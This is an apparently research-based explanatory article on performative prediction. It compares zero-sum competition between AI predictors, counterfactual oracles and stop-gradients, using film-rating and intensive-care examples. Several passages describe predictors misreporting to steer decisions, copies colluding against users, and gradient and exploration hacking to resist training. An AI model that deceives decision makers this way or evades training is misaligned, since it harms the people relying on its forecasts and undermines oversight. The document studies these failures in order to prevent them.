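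An experiment that combined these elements would need many decisions in which forecasts affect the choice. Human decisions would probably cost too much, so Hudson has suggested letting simple AI systems make them and mixing the resulting episodes into a language model's training. Older language models could write the decision problems. However, the model might learn to avoid manipulation only in problems of this kind. On the funding page of Principled Agents, Johannes Treutlein, who has worked with Hudson on performative prediction, recommends that the group test its ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks.

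## Unequal knowledge, collusion and vaguely described actions

The theorem about zero-sum scores assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one predictor knows more than another, switching actions no longer affects their scores equally, and the better-informed predictor can again gain by steering the decision.

### A rival that knows less

Suppose that one predictor knows the true chance *q* of a good outcome under the action taken and reports it honestly, while its rival reports *r*. Under the quadratic score, the first predictor's expected zero-sum score is

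2(*r* − *q*)²

Zero-sum competition cancels out the unpredictability of the outcome, as intended, but the rival's error remains and can differ from one action to the next. The better predictor therefore gains most when the decision maker takes the action the rival is most wrong about.

A rival that knows nothing might report 50% for every action. The expression then becomes 2(*q* − 0.5)², which is highest when the outcome is nearly certain. An honest predictor with no rival earns the same score, apart from a constant, so competing against an ignorant rival brings back the original preference for predictable actions.

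In Hudson's example, two predictors state how a user would rate each film. They are about equally good, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other gains whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much the user would like it. A slight exaggeration barely reduces its accuracy, and it still beats its rival by a wide margin on this film. The weaker predictor would do better if the user watched something else, but under the optimistic rule it can't deter the user by predicting a low rating.

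In simple cases, the optimistic rule limits the damage. Suppose there are two outcomes, predictions are scored with the quadratic score, and the rival honestly reports beliefs that are never off by more than 5 percentage points. The better predictor won't overstate an action's chance of the better outcome by more than 5 points, because it would lose to its rival on that action. It also can't hide the best action, because the rival's report understates that action's chance by at most 5 points. The decision maker therefore chooses an action whose chance of the better outcome is at most 10 points below that of the best action. This limit doesn't hold if the rival makes a huge error, as with *Pulp Fiction*.

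Training the two predictors together might keep their errors small. Hudson agrees that gradient descent tends to close any gap between them, but says that nobody knows how small the gap has to be and that it may start out large. Predictors of similar ability might also find it hard to guess where one knows more than the other, so manipulation might not be worth the accuracy they would lose. Hudson considers this a stopgap and doesn't expect it to work for very powerful models.

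### When each predictor knows something different

The problem is harder when each predictor has private information. The decision maker's choice then reveals something about what the other predictors reported, and a predictor can account for this before it reports.

Suppose a plan's chance of success depends on two facts, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The chance is 80% if both are favourable, 50% if one is, and 20% if neither is. Each predictor knows only one of the facts. The decision maker also has an alternative with a known 40% chance of success, and chooses the plan only if at least one predictor gives it more than a 40% chance.

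A predictor whose fact is unfavourable believes that the plan has a 35% chance, halfway between 50% and 20%. If it reports 35%, the decision maker takes the plan only if the rival's fact is favourable, and in that case the true chance is 50%. The honest report is therefore 15 points too low whenever the decision maker takes the plan. A report of 40% would be only 10 points too low and would lead to the same decisions, so the predictor does better by reporting 40%, which it doesn't believe. Reporting 50% would be a mistake, because the decision maker would take the plan even when both facts are unfavourable.

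Each predictor generally has an incentive to report what it would believe about an action after learning that the decision maker had chosen it. Hudson spent a large part of the project looking for a score and a decision rule that would make predictors with private information honest, and now doubts that such a combination exists. Hudson suggests that future work loosen the assumption of equal information and study how predictors' regret changes as they learn each other's information.

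Hudson also conjectures that repeated public predictions could solve the problem. The predictors would start from the same beliefs, receive private information, and announce their predictions several times. Under a suitable score and decision rule, they would converge on the beliefs they would have if they had pooled everything they knew. The idea resembles the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree.

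In the example, one honest round would be enough. A predictor with bad news would announce 35% and one with good news 65%, and both would then know that the true chance was 50%. But the predictor with bad news could announce 65% instead. A rival with good news would then conclude that both facts were favourable and report 80% in the final round, while the liar would report the true 50%. If the decision maker took the plan, the liar would outscore its rival by 0.18 on average. A proof of the conjecture would have to rule out such early lies.

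### Copies of one model

Two copies of the same model have the same beliefs if they see the same information. But the argument for honesty also requires each copy to treat the other's report as fixed. If a copy expects its rival to match its report, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports. It then has no reason to report honestly, even about the action that the decision maker takes.

A model meets the requirement if it follows causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what the choice causes. One copy's report doesn't cause the other's, so a causal reasoner treats its rival's report as given and does best by being honest. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice reveals, and a model's choice to lie is strong evidence that its copy is lying too. Hudson regards it as an open problem to ensure that models reason causally and continue to do so.

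Recent language models differ in how they reason about similar opponents. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

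Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%. Some models also cooperated when the stated similarity came from comparing random coin tosses, so a model might treat another as its copy on very weak grounds.

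None of these models was making forecasts for a score, but the results show that developers can't assume a model will reason causally. Causal reasoning may also become less common as models become more capable. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Hudson's training against an exact copy matched causal reasoning because the program held the copy's report constant, but a more capable model might reason differently once it understood that it was competing with itself.

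A reader of Hudson's early work suggested giving two instances of a model slightly different inputs. For example, the program could randomly change ten ratings in a list of 1,000 film ratings for each instance, so that neither had a predictable advantage. Hudson replied that a small change in the input might abruptly change a prediction, and that predictors anticipating this might distort their reports. The reader also suggested disturbing the model's internal activity, much as dropout did in Hudson's experiments.

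### How similar different models are

If developers use different models instead of copies, the theorem applies only if the models' beliefs match closely. Several groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

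The overlap was greater still on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so on about 8% of the questions the best model was wrong and another was right. A predictor could exploit this kind of advantage on particular questions, even over models that mostly share its mistakes.

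Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, correcting for wrong answers that almost every model tends to choose. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. The models shared more errors than chance would explain, but their beliefs were far from identical.

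Probability forecasts are closer to what Hudson's scheme needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas it is typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

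Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event produces similar errors in all the models, which raises the correlation between their errors. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves only the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's figures imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (as a root mean square), which leaves plenty of room for one predictor to have a large lead over another on a zero-sum score.

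Newer models may make more similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts on 113 questions, while Grok 4 differed more. All the models received research gathered in advance, so the test is weak evidence about models that search for information separately and may find different things.

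Aitchison and colleagues wanted the most accurate average forecast, and Grok 4 was the most useful model in the group because it disagreed with the others. A developer using zero-sum competition would instead choose models that agree.

### Collusion

Two predictors that care only about their zero-sum scores cannot both gain by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss, whether scores are counted in one episode or added up over many. They can collude only if training has given at least one of them some other goal. For example, each might want the decision maker to take particular actions. The first could then go along with the second's lies in one episode, and the second could do the same for the first in another.

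A commenter on Hudson's early work argued that training should prevent collusion, because colluding predictors could improve their scores by being honest. In ordinary training on recorded outcomes, a model could keep performing badly on average only through a failure of gradient descent or through gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. In reinforcement learning, it could instead use exploration hacking, which means never trying the better answers, so that training cannot reward them. The commenter thought collusion during training would otherwise be rare or come in a burst that training soon corrected.

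This argument works best for predictions that are scored. If two predictors both understate the value of the best action but are accurate about the one the decision maker takes, their error is never scored. Either could gain by telling the truth about the best action, but training reinforces this only if one of them tries a correction large enough to change the decision. Sometimes taking other acceptable actions would penalize such lies. Developers can't detect collusion from the average zero-sum score, which is zero whether the predictors are honest or colluding.

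Hudson also argues in early work that predictors with no reason to influence later episodes are less likely to develop the long-term plans that such deals require. The equilibrium proof doesn't cover this claim, which is about what training tends to produce. Copies of a model might also collude more easily than different models would. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar AI agents could cooperate against users or other people. Their experiments used games in which both players could gain by cooperating, so the results apply to predictors that have acquired a shared goal, not to those whose only goal is a higher zero-sum score.

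### Actions that leave something out

A conditional prediction can still influence its own outcome if the action is described too vaguely. Suppose someone is choosing between pizza and a burger for lunch, and asks a predictor how they would rate each meal. "Have a burger" doesn't specify a restaurant. A predicted rating of 6 might send the diner to a familiar chain, where they would give the meal a 6, while a predicted 9 might send them to a better restaurant, where they would give it a 9. Both predictions would be accurate, so the predictor could steer the diner by choosing between them.

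Naming the restaurant reduces the prediction's influence but doesn't eliminate it. Hudson notes that a diner who reads that they won't enjoy their meal at a restaurant might order something cheap there. Specifying the dish as well would reduce the influence further, but every added detail multiplies the number of actions, and nobody could read separate predictions for millions of them.

Hudson's solution is to search by halves. The decision maker divides the actions into two groups, asks what will happen if the final choice comes from each group, and keeps the group with the better prediction. They then divide that group the same way and continue until one action remains. This takes about log₂ of the number of actions, so a thousand actions require 10 comparisons and a million require 20. The groups can follow natural categories, such as the type of food, then the restaurant, then the dish.

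Grouping a good action with bad ones doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Suppose the diner has a 70% chance of enjoying the first of four dishes, 10% for the second, 60% for the third and 50% for the fourth. The first group contains the first two dishes, and the second contains the other two. The second group has the higher average, but the predictors know that the diner will pick the best dish from the group that is kept. The predictors therefore predict 70% for the first group and 60% for the second, and the diner keeps the first.

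The proof works backwards from the last comparison, which is between two single actions. The original theorem applies there, so the decision maker chooses the better one. In the comparison before that, choosing a group therefore amounts to choosing the best action in it, and the theorem applies again. The same step works for each earlier comparison, back to the first. Predictors don't gain by misreporting early to influence a later round, because their expected zero-sum score is zero in every later round, whichever group remains.

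The search relies on accurate predictions in every round. If each prediction can be off by 1 percentage point, a comparison of two predictions can be off by 2, and over 20 comparisons the errors could add up to 40 points in the worst case. The predictors must also predict the decision maker's choices in all later rounds.

The decision maker can also take a shortcut that uses only one comparison. They ask a predictor which action they will choose, then compare that action with all the others as a group. If the predictor names the best action, the decision maker prefers it and the search ends. If it names any other action, the group contains a better one, so the decision maker rejects the named action and the prediction is false. The predictor therefore can't get an inferior action chosen just by naming it. Hudson notes that the proof requires this first prediction to have an ordinary score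 rather than a zero-sum one. If the predictor makes an honest mistake, the decision maker has ruled out only one action and still has to search the rest.

### Influence that the score ignores

A zero-sum score removes a predictor's incentive to change the world without giving it an incentive to avoid doing so. Suppose a user would rate one film higher than any other available tonight, but watching it would narrow their tastes for years. Honest predictors would report the high rating, and the user would probably watch the film. The change in the user's tastes wouldn't affect the predictors' scores, so they would have no reason to prevent it.

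The score also doesn't override preferences that a predictor acquired elsewhere in training. In the bank-run example, competing predictors score the same at every fixed point, so even a slight preference for one outcome could determine which forecast the designated predictor publishes. A developer who wants predictors to avoid side effects would have to reward that separately, or the decision maker would have to ask about those effects and take them into account.

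### Reading an honest prediction

The theorem also assumes that the decision maker can tell which set of predicted probabilities they prefer. Hudson thinks people already struggle with predictions covering ten or more outcomes, and sometimes with slightly fewer. Useful predictions about a policy or a new technology might need to cover thousands.

Hudson suggests using a debate to help people read the predictions. Two AI systems would take turns grouping the outcomes by what they have in common. Ideally, the first would propose the fewest groups such that dividing them further would not change the decision maker's mind. Both debaters would refer to the same prediction, so they could mislead people only by choosing which parts of it to reveal. Hudson thinks the debaters should probably be separate models from the predictors, so that their goals don't interfere.

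Even a short, honest prediction can mislead, because it covers only what people will observe. If an action would lead a hospital to record deaths as discharges, an accurate prediction of its records would make the action look excellent. Getting an AI system to explain what causes the observations it predicts is an open problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Zero-sum competition doesn't solve it, because it scores predictions against the same misleading records.

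## Erasure, blocked gradients and competition compared on one case

Suppose a certain type of patient has a 20% risk of death with extra care and a 95% risk without it. Doctors give the extra care only if the predicted risk of death exceeds 70%, so patients without a prediction don't get it. The case is a variant of Hudson's intensive care example, in which the risk without extra care was 90%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 would die on average if they all received the care, and 950 if none did.

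As in the Covid-19 example, no published prediction can be correct, because a prediction of 70% or less leads to a risk of 95%, and any higher prediction leads to a risk of 20%.

### A lone predictor

Under the quadratic score, five possible reports would earn a lone predictor the following.

| Reported risk | Do doctors give extra care? | Actual risk | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | No | 95% | −0.220 |
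| 50% | No | 95% | 0.500 |
| 70% | No | 95% | 0.780 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.160 |
| 95% | Yes | 20% | −0.445 |

The report that scores best is 70%, the highest that doesn't prompt care, so all 1,000 patients go untreated. A report just above 70% would save most of them but score about 0.60 lower. Of that difference, 0.225 arises because the outcome is harder to predict when patients receive care. The other 0.375 arises because 70% is further from the 20% risk with care than from the 95% risk without it.

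A lower cutoff would change the result. With a cutoff of 40%, the predictor's best report would be just above 40%, and the doctors would give the care. But to know which cutoff works, the hospital would already need to know the two risks.

### Blocked gradients

A stop-gradient leaves only the fitting term, which is four times the difference between the actual risk and the report. Just below the cutoff, the actual risk is 25 points above the report, so the term is 1. Just above the cutoff, the actual risk is 50 points below the report, so the term is −2. Training therefore pushes the report up until it crosses the cutoff, then pushes it back down twice as hard.

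With small steps, the report hovers around 70% and is at or below the cutoff about two thirds of the time. About 667 of the 1,000 patients go untreated, and about 700 die.

The predictor reports about 70% for everyone, although two thirds of the patients have a 95% risk of dying and the rest have a 20% risk. Its record still looks excellent, because 70% of the patients die. Its average score is 0.58, the same as an honest predictor would get for an event with a 70% chance. An auditor would discover the two risk levels only by separating the patients who received extra care from those who didn't.

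Repeated risk minimisation doesn't solve the problem, because its reports alternate between 95% and 20%. Half of the patients go untreated, about 575 die, and every prediction is off by 75 percentage points.

The hospital could create a fixed point by replacing the cutoff with a lottery in which each patient's chance of extra care equals the predicted risk, *p*. The actual risk would be 0.95 − 0.75*p*, and training would settle on a prediction of about 54%. That prediction would be accurate, but 46% of the patients would get no extra care and about 543 would die.

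*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar warning about blood clot risk scores. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A stable score might be 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than a 50% untreated risk calls for.

### Erasure

A counterfactual oracle learns only from patients whose doctors never saw its answer. Those doctors don't give extra care, 95% of their patients die, and the oracle learns to report 95%. When other doctors read the 95% figure, they give the care and the risk falls to 20%. The answer is 75 percentage points too high for every patient whose doctors read it, but it leads to the right decision. If the hospital hides one answer in ten, 900 of the 1,000 patients receive care and about 275 die.

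This good result depends on what doctors do when they have no prediction. If they gave extra care as a precaution, only 20% of the patients with erased answers would die, and the oracle would report 20%. Doctors who read this would withhold the extra care, and 95% of their patients would die. The oracle's answer would be correct, but the doctors would have mistaken the risk with extra care for the risk without it.

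Even when doctors give no extra care by default, the oracle's answer doesn't show whether extra care helps. For patients whose risk is 95% with or without extra care, the oracle would also report 95%, and the doctors would give them care that doesn't help. For patients whose risk is 60% without extra care and 5% with it, the oracle would report 60%, and the doctors would withhold the care.

The difference between the oracle's prediction and the death rate among treated patients is a sign of success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simple setting with one treatment and a cutoff. The result applies to a model that is well calibrated on past patients, meaning that its stated risks match how often the outcome occurred. If the model is still well calibrated after doctors start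 using it, either it hasn't changed whom they treat or the changes made no difference to the outcome.

A hospital that judged the oracle by its published answers would see an error of 75 points and might withdraw a system that saves about 675 lives per 1,000 patients. It might also retrain the oracle on the patients who had received care because of its answers. The new version would report 20%, so the next patients would go untreated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this kind of retraining naive updating, and suggest updating a score only on a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors receive no score.

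### Asking for both risks

The doctors can instead ask for two conditional predictions, the patient's risk with extra care and the risk without it, and choose the option with the lower predicted risk. If a lone predictor honestly reports 20% with care and 95% without, the doctors give the care and the predictor's expected score is 0.68. If it instead claims that the risk with care is 97%, the doctors withhold the care and its expected score rises to 0.905.

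As in Othman and Sandholm's example, the lie doesn't show up in the predictor's record. The repeated-outcome penalty that Boeken and colleagues propose wouldn't discourage the lie, because it penalises only errors about the action taken, and the predictor makes no such error whether it lies or tells the truth.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how an accurate model can do similar harm without dishonesty. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with a long predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, but their tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit, and they die even sooner. The model then distinguishes long-lived from short-lived patients better than before, so it would score higher on an accuracy check.

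Now suppose the hospital scores two equally well-informed predictors against each other and uses the optimistic rule, so the doctors go by the lowest risk that either predictor reports for each option. If both report a 20% risk with care and a 95% risk without it, the doctors give the care. If both instead reported a 97% risk with care, the doctors would withhold it. But either predictor could then raise its expected zero-sum score from zero to 1.19 by reporting the true 20%, because its own score would be 0.68 and its rival's about −0.51.

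In this case, the two predictors have little reason to be accurate about the risk without care. For example, both could report 50%, and neither could gain by exposing the error. To get the doctors to withhold care, a predictor would have to claim that the risk without it is below 20%, and would then be off by at least 75 points. The doctors learn which option is better and the risk with care, but not necessarily how much the care helps. They would need to know that if they had too few beds for everyone, and a counterfactual oracle could tell them the risk without care.

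This result requires both competition and the two-part question. If a designated predictor published only one risk and a hidden rival then predicted the outcome, the designated predictor would do best by publishing 70%. Its expected score would be −0.125, compared with about −0.50 for a report just above the cutoff. All the patients would go untreated, as with a lone predictor.

The two-part question also helps a predictor with blocked gradients. Suppose it starts by reporting a 50% risk for both options, and the doctors withhold care when the risks are equal. Training raises the reported risk without care above 50%, so the doctors start giving care, and training then lowers the reported risk with care to 20%. But if the predictor starts at 97% with care and 90% without it, the doctors never give care, so training raises the 90% to 95% but never corrects the 97%. Training against an exact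 copy has the same weakness, because it produces the same updates.

### A rival that knows nothing

Suppose the second predictor always reports 50% for both options, and the doctors average the two predictors' reports. If the first predictor is honest, the averages are 35% with care and 72.5% without it. The doctors give the care, and the first predictor's expected zero-sum score is 0.18.

If the first predictor instead claims a 97% risk with care, that average rises to 73.5% and the doctors withhold the care. The first predictor's expected score rises to 0.405 because its rival is further from the truth about untreated patients.

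Under the optimistic rule, the same lie leaves both options at 50%, the rival's figure. It succeeds only if the doctors break ties against giving care. If the rival instead reported 45% for untreated patients, the lie would succeed without a tie and earn 0.50.

A better-informed rival removes this incentive. Suppose the rival reports a 30% risk of death with care and 80% without it, and the doctors again average the reports. Even if the first predictor reported 100% with care, the average would be only 65%. To get the care withheld, it would also have to report less than 50% without care. Its expected score would then be about −0.36, compared with 0.02 for an honest report.

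The hospital could detect unequal knowledge by watching the scores. Two equally informed predictors each average zero, so a lasting lead for one of them suggests that it knows more. The lead doesn't show whether that predictor is lying.

The hospital could also do without competition here, because everyone agrees that survival is the better outcome. It could score a single predictor with a rule built from *G*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the reported risk of death. An honest report then earns 0.64 if the doctors give the care and 0.0025 if they don't, so the predictor has no reason to make the doctors withhold it. Competition is more useful when the outcomes are harder to value, such as survival with different disabilities.

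### What a scored answer costs

If the hospital erases each answer with probability ε, it needs about *n*/ε patients to obtain *n* scored answers. With ε = 0.1, it needs about 1,000 patients to obtain 100 scored answers, with a standard deviation of about 95. The 100 patients whose answers are erased go untreated, which raises each one's risk of death by 75 percentage points. The hospital therefore expects 75 more deaths than if it had treated everyone.

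If one answer in a hundred is erased, getting the same 100 scored answers takes about 10,000 patients. The hospital still expects 75 extra deaths, spread over ten times as many people. Rarer erasure lowers each patient's chance of going without care, but each scored answer still adds an expected 0.75 deaths.

If the oracle starts out badly wrong, rarer erasure leads to more extra deaths in total. Suppose its first risk estimate is 50%, and it then looks only at patients whose answers were erased, estimating the risk as the number of deaths plus one, divided by the number of patients plus two. If the first two such patients die, which happens nine times in ten, the estimate rises to 75% and doctors start giving care. Reaching two erasures takes about 20 patients if one answer in ten is erased, and about 200 if one in a hundred is. Nobody gets the care until then, which leads to about 15 extra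 deaths in the first case and 150 in the second. A hospital could avoid this by training the oracle on records from before anyone used it, and then using erasure only to detect changes.

The number of scored answers needed depends on the decision. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of a holdout set of *n* people out of *N* as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on *n* people. A larger holdout set improves the score but leaves more people without it.

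For 10,000 patients like those in our example, the best holdout set has only about 15 people, and about 15 more deaths are expected than if everyone received care. The hospital only has to learn whether the untreated risk exceeds 70%, so 100 scored answers would be far more than it needs. A real score has to distinguish many kinds of patients, so it requires more data.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the formula to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Haidar-Wehbe's team assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years. Using published figures and synthetic training data, they estimated that the best size for the holdout set was 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6%.

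Their second estimation method gave a holdout size of 13,313, but the expected number of cases over five years hardly changed, at 8,164 instead of 8,172. They advise choosing a holdout set that is slightly too large over one that is slightly too small, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the set is too small. If the score's mean squared error falls in proportion to the number of people it is trained on, the best holdout size grows with the square root of *N*, so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

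The women in this holdout set still receive ordinary care, including aspirin if their doctors recommend it. According to the figures Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use, a holdout patient has an extra risk of two or three in a thousand, compared with 75 in a hundred in the intensive care example. They acknowledge that some hospitals could not accept leaving even one patient without a score, and a hospital that knew its patients had a 95% risk without extra care would surely be one of them.

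*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers ways to avoid withholding scores. A system could give less weight to outcomes its earlier predictions had influenced, although this would leave it with less data. It might also learn from patients whose doctors had no AI prediction, or who received treatment despite a poor one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set. Doctors who withhold care despite a predicted 95% risk probably have unusual reasons, so their patients may not be typical.

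Competition scores every episode and hides no answers. It requires a second prediction for each patient, which takes little extra compute if the same network produces both. But if the doctors give the care to all 1,000 patients, there are no outcomes without it. The predictors then have to get the untreated risk from another source, such as old records, and there will be no way to tell if it has changed.

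A real hospital could encounter this problem with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that doesn't offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. The model puts some patients with stem-cell transplants and severe lung failure in this group. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, nobody finds out, because they never receive it. Two predictors trained on the same old records would agree on the outdated survival estimate.

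To check the untreated risk, a hospital with competing predictors would have to withhold care from some patients, which causes the same 0.75 deaths per patient as erasure. Hudson's method of randomising among acceptable actions lets doctors avoid withholding care, but then they get no new data about untreated patients. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In its worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample that a model learns from but self-defeating in the wider population.

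### Choosing a method

Some predictions need none of these methods. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasts that covered only a short period, during which new policies were unlikely to have much effect. An ordinary proper score works for such forecasts.

Erasure is the better choice when the user wants to know what happens if nobody reads the answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want to estimate a patient's risk under ordinary practice, so that doctors can decide whether to do more. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded for this estimate, whereas competing predictors may misstate it once doctors choose to give care. Erasure is also better for asking what researchers would have written if they had never seen the prediction.

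Erasure also suits questions where a missing answer does little harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as examples. Erasure can work when readers might react in too many ways to list, because it requires specifying only one situation, in which nobody reads the answer. And it doesn't need a second predictor with the same knowledge.

Competition is better when each missing answer is dangerous, the decision maker can clearly describe a few possible actions, and the predictors have nearly the same information. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists zero-sum competition as a potential solution when several models already make predictions about the same population, such as universities' separate admissions models. But the information available to those models may differ too much for Hudson's guarantee to apply.

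Blocked gradients are the easiest method to adopt for a developer who already trains on recorded outcomes. They work best when people react gradually and the only fixed point is harmless. They are a poor choice for a single published prediction when there is a sharp cutoff, as in the hospital example.

Whichever method a hospital uses, it needs to check whether patients do better, because a model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to that. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers can see the predictions, then compares their patients' outcomes. A counterfactual oracle can also learn from the outcomes in the group without access, because the caregivers there didn't read the predictions. As with erasure, however, patients in that group miss any benefit the predictions would have brought.

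The table compares the methods for 1,000 patients. Extra deaths are relative to giving everyone the care. The erasure row assumes a trained oracle and one erasure in ten.

| Method | Answer obtained | What must hold | How failure would show | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone predictor, one risk | 70%, which leads to a risk of 95% | The report must not affect the outcome, which is false here | Deaths exceed the prediction by 25 points | 750 extra deaths |
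| Blocked gradients, one risk | About 70%, right only on average | A harmless fixed point exists, and no search or selection rewards steering | Death rates differ sharply between treated and untreated patients | 500 extra deaths |
| Erasure | 95%, the risk if nobody reads the answer | The scorer is secure, the oracle cares only about the current episode, and readers know what doctors do without an answer | Errors appear in erased episodes; errors in the others are expected | 75 extra deaths, and one answer in ten lost |
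| Lone predictor, both risks | 97% with care (false) and 95% without | The predictor must not gain from the choice of action, which is false here | Only trying the care would reveal the lie | 750 extra deaths |
| Two competing predictors, both risks | 20% with care; the 95% without it may be misstated | The predictors know the same things and don't collude, and the actions are fully described | One predictor keeps a lead; shared errors about untreated patients stay hidden | No extra deaths, but a second prediction and no data on untreated patients |
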